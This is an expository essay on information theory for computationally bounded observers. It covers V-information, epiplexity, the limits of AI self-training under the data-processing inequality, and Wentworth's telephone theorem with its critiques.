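V-information depends on the choice of V as well as the data. In the exclusive-or example, a small neural network would get 1 bit from the same input that gives logistic regression nothing. Hewitt and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) takes this approach to argue that audio-language models represent intonation in a form that simple rules can extract, yet fail to use it. Researchers can choose V this way when they set the question, but in privacy the attacker chooses V. The two-layer network that recovered the hidden attribute would have failed against a one-time pad, where the mutual information itself is zero.

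The chain rule also no longer holds, so the total number of bits needed to record two variables can depend on which one is recorded first. An observer who cannot factor needs no further bits for the product of two primes after recording the primes, but does need further bits for the primes after recording the product. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this failure and suggested that the chain rule might hold if V contained all rules that run in polynomial time. If factoring is hard, the example of the primes counts against that suggestion. Processing can help for a related reason. The proof of the data-processing inequality relies on the processed version adding no information for someone who has the original, but for logistic regression, Z adds a full bit to A and B.

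V also limits which rules an observer may use, but doesn't account for the computation needed to find them. For one fixed RSA key, a decryption program with the private key built in is short and fast. If V contains all fast programs, it includes this one, so the ciphertext has complete V-information about the message even though nobody can find the program. Xu and colleagues avoided this in their RSA example by limiting V to language-processing functions. Varying the key from message to message would also work.

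V-information also does not describe the rule a system actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) separates three possible causes of poor predictions: too little information arrives, the allowed rules cannot use it, or training has not found the best allowed rule. V-information does not reflect the third cause.

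The blogger lydianottingham objects that these papers take useful processing steps as given, when in reality someone has to learn them, often from far more data than they are later applied to. Choosing a step can therefore add information. This is right about one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, in which the processing step subtracts the true average from a count. The observer does not know that average, so the step supplies it. The objection is also fair for BERT, whose weights are learned from a large body of text. It is less convincing for RSA, where the public key already determines the private one and the eavesdropper lacks only computing time.

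The exclusive-or is a counterexample to the general form of the objection. It is a fixed operation that nobody has to learn from data, and it still raises the V-information from 0 to 1 bit. Choosing it to suit the problem takes at most 4 bits, once, because there are only 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, while the gain is 1 bit for every example. The choice is unnecessary if the processing step instead includes the product A × B as an extra input. Logistic regression can then represent all 16 functions, so the same step works whichever of them Y is.

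Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) note in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that physicists' simulations of particle collisions similarly turn structure that was only implicit in a theory into a form that a limited observer can use. For a trained network like BERT, some of the gain in usable information comes from such computation and some from its training data, and V-information does not separate the two.

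## When do the data-processing and coding theorems mislead about AI?

The data-processing inequality and the coding theorems limit what any observer could get out of data, however much it computed. An observer with limited computation may be far below that limit, and more processing can then bring it closer. The theorems mislead when people treat the fixed limit as proof that an AI system cannot improve.

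Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives a simple example of the gap. A data set marks one of n equally likely positions, and a reader has time to inspect b of them. The reader finds the mark with probability b/n, and otherwise n − b positions remain. The average gain in bits is therefore

log₂ n − (1 − b/n) log₂(n − b).

If a mark is equally likely to be in any of 8 positions, a reader who inspects none of them gains 0 bits about its location, one who inspects two gains 1.06 bits on average, and one who inspects all eight gains 3 bits. The data have 3 bits of mutual information with the mark's position in every case, so a reader who inspects more positions learns more without receiving any new data.

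### Data that no efficient program can compress

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Suppose it stretches 256 bits to a million. The seed determines the string, so the entropy is at most 256 bits, and the source coding theorem allows a code of about that length. An encoder could send the seed instead of the string, but finding it by trying seeds until the output matched could take 2^256 attempts.

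An efficient compressor that doesn't know the seed cannot shrink the generator's output much below a million bits. No code can shorten as many as one in 500,000 truly random strings by 20 bits or more, because there are too few strings that short. A compressor that regularly saved 20 bits on the generator's output would therefore be an efficient way to tell that output from random strings, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

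This argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if one-way functions do, but nobody has proved that there are such functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The formal result also concerns seeds of growing length, so the security of a particular generator with a 256-bit seed is a further assumption.

Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg proved in *On the Inherent Intractability of Certain Coding Problems* (1978) that decoding an arbitrary linear code over a noisy channel is NP-hard. A linear code is one whose check digits are sums of message digits. No efficient method can decode all such codes unless P = NP, so engineers use codes whose structure makes decoding easy.

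### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data into a part that a bounded observer can learn and a part that looks random to it. They consider all programs P that can generate data and calculate the probability of any possible data set X within a time limit T. The best program, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

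Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P. Epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P*. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P*.

Suppose a program needs 20 bits to specify that a coin lands heads nine times in ten. For 10,000 tosses, those 20 bits shorten the encoded data by about 5,300 bits, so the best program includes them. For 10 tosses, they would save only about 5 bits, so the best program leaves them out. This is why epiplexity typically grows with the size of the data set.

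Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other program does. The same is true of pseudorandom bits for an observer limited to polynomial time. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

Counting the program's length only partly fixes V-information's problem with built-in private keys. Including the key makes the program longer, but if the data contain enough messages under one key, the best program still includes it. In practice, Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by training neural networks and counting the computation for training as well as for prediction.

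### Cellular automata and chess

Their clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule computes each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero under every rule. The models' results were very different:

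| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | not left | low | low |
| 30 | left xor (centre or right) | high | low |
| 54 | centre xor (left or right) | medium | high |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps just move the row 48 places. The models learned this quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cell is outside the brackets, but rule 30 produces what looks like noise, while rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide in ways a model can learn.

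More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In a second experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the last row directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, however, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the short rule, so it no longer needed a catalogue of patterns. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

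The order of the data does not affect Shannon entropy, and the chess experiment tested whether it matters in practice. Finzi and colleagues trained models on games from the website Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. It is straightforward to work out the position from the moves, but hard to work out the moves from the position. Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets. After further training on new tasks, the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles.

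Finzi and colleagues also compared natural data sets. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. This fits the experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images.

These figures are all estimates, because nobody can search every program. The simpler method adds up how far the training loss was above its final value over the whole run. Finzi and colleagues call it heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be a bound. Their more rigorous method trains a second model on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank data sets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026)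 adds that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train a model directly.

The theory guarantees much less structure than the experiments suggest. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues proved that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Doubling the length adds only a constant to this guaranteed minimum, while estimates for some natural data grow as a power of the length. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will be useful for a particular task, as the chess puzzles show.

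### Can a model improve by training on its own output?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the data-processing inequality to self-training. Let X be the truth about a task and Z_t the model after t rounds. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, then X → Z_t → output → Z_{t+1} is a chain, and

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

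The inequality shows only that the model cannot gain information about X. Li and colleagues expect it to lose some in practice, because samples are finite and training is imperfect. Suppose each model estimates a coin's probability of heads, p, from 100 tosses simulated by the previous model. The average estimate doesn't change, but p(1 − p), a measure of variety, shrinks on average by 1% per generation and halves after 69 generations. Eventually the models predict only heads or only tails.

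Li and colleagues saw a similar decline. They had a model judge answers by criteria it inferred itself, and repeatedly trained it on its earlier judgments. The model accepted fewer answers in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

In their account, an outside signal S can prevent this if I(X;S|D) > 0, meaning that S provides information about X that is missing from the training data D. Their examples include program tests, proof checkers and graders that stay fixed while the model changes. Many systems that people call self-improving use such signals, so the inequality for closed loops doesn't apply to them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows outside signals in its definition, which requires only that the process be automated and repeated.

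An earlier version of Zenil's paper, from January 2026, went further by describing collapse as inevitable once the share of fresh real data falls towards zero. It concluded that a closed loop allows no growth in intelligence, but made an exception for systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because the rules of a game provide a perfect test of success. It also used Immanuel Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgments to argue that current generative AI cannot produce truly new knowledge.

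The September version treats Kant's distinction as only an analogy and accepts that a neural network can generate a novel proposition. Its argument about self-training is narrower. A model Q′ that learns to imitate a distribution Q minimises

H(Q) + D(Q‖Q′),

where D(Q‖Q′) is the number of extra bits it costs to encode data from Q with the probabilities of Q′. The minimum is at Q′ = Q, so a model that imitates itself perfectly stays as it is. Sampling errors can change it, but they don't push it towards the truth. Improvement therefore requires something besides imitation, such as a search or a test.

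This narrower argument is sound, but the extra ingredient need not come from outside. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question in a set correctly. The majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time, and a new model trained on the majority answers could match that accuracy with one answer per question. The new model has no more mutual information with the truth than the old one, because the old model's probabilities already determined which answer it favoured. The method fails on questions where the old model favours the wrong answer, since voting then makes that answer more likely.

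Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create learnable structure. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, yet its trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play well. They also argue that predicting data can require more structure than generating them. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. For synthetic data, they recommend transformations that have no simple and efficient inverse. This condition alone is not enough, since the cellular automaton rule 30 seems to meet it and the models learned nothing from its output.

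Li and colleagues measure what an observer with unlimited computation could infer from a model. Finzi and colleagues measure what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, so both can be right about the same training loop. For a particular system, the important question is whether it lacks facts or computation.

### Proof checkers and a lost coin toss

Proof checkers are a hard case for Li and colleagues' criterion. A checker's public rules and the candidate proof together determine its verdict. If D includes the rules, a reasoner with unlimited computation could predict every verdict, so I(X;S|D) = 0 and the verdicts only save computation. The verdicts would add Shannon information only if D lacked the rules. This is an inference from the criterion, and Li and colleagues count proof checkers as outside signals.

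The difficulty is the same as in the scandal of deduction. If the axioms settle a question, the answer has zero entropy for a reasoner who knows them and has unlimited computing power. The inequality for self-training then reduces to 0 ≤ 0, which sets no limit on how much mathematics a model with limited computing power can learn.

AI systems guided by automatic checks reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to Li and colleagues. A mathematical proof gives no new information to a reasoner with unlimited computation, because the result already follows from the axioms, but finding the proof is hard for a person or program with limited computation.

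Suppose someone tossed a coin a century ago and nobody recorded the result. If nothing that survives depends on how it landed, the mutual information between the toss and all available data is zero. In this case the data-processing inequality does limit what a model can learn, and no amount of self-training or proof search can help it guess the result better than chance.

### Information that survives over distance

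An argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also relies on the data-processing inequality. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) considers a message M₀ that passes through many stages M₁, M₂ and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise or go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each stage must preserve almost all the remaining information about M₀.

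If the earlier chain of coin-toss witnesses is extended to ten, the last report provides only 0.008 bits about the toss. The limit is zero. Wentworth showed that a stage preserves information perfectly only if some quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

If every player gets the number of words right, the length of the message is preserved even if the words change. The equality may also hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error each time. The average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, and eventually becomes as informative about the original as a single copy would be.

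Wentworth applies this to a closed box of gas, where collisions scramble the details of the molecules' motion but the energy, volume and number of molecules persist. He believes most human concepts are also summaries that remain relevant far away. If so, AI systems might learn many of the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to understand the systems and to specify what they should do.

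A comment on Wentworth's post objects that people can recover lost information, for instance by asking a speaker to repeat something. The theorem still holds, because the speaker's memory is part of the stage and has preserved the message. A stage must therefore include every route by which information could travel. The gas example also depends on real randomness. If molecules followed exact, reversible laws, their later state would retain all the information about their earlier state, and only bounded observers would lose track of it. Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty for this randomness, which chaotic motion amplifies.

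Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, proved a version of the theorem but found that it supports much less than Wentworth claimed. The theorem describes an infinite limit, while useful concepts work over limited distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving information fits into a small summary, although Wentworth had called this "basically proven". Wentworth agreed in his reply, *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, that this claim was too strong.

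Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about representation is the most relevant to bounded observers. They consider a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Its output has the largest possible mutual information with its input but is no practical help in finding it. Similarly, an encrypted message that every player copies perfectly would pass through any number of stages intact and remain unreadable to anyone without the key. Two AI systems could therefore represent the same information about the world in ways that neither could translate into the other's. Chan, Lang and Jenner conclude that a complete theory of shared concepts has to cover how minds represent them. They think a version of information theory with computational limits might preserve most of the existing results but could also require important changes.
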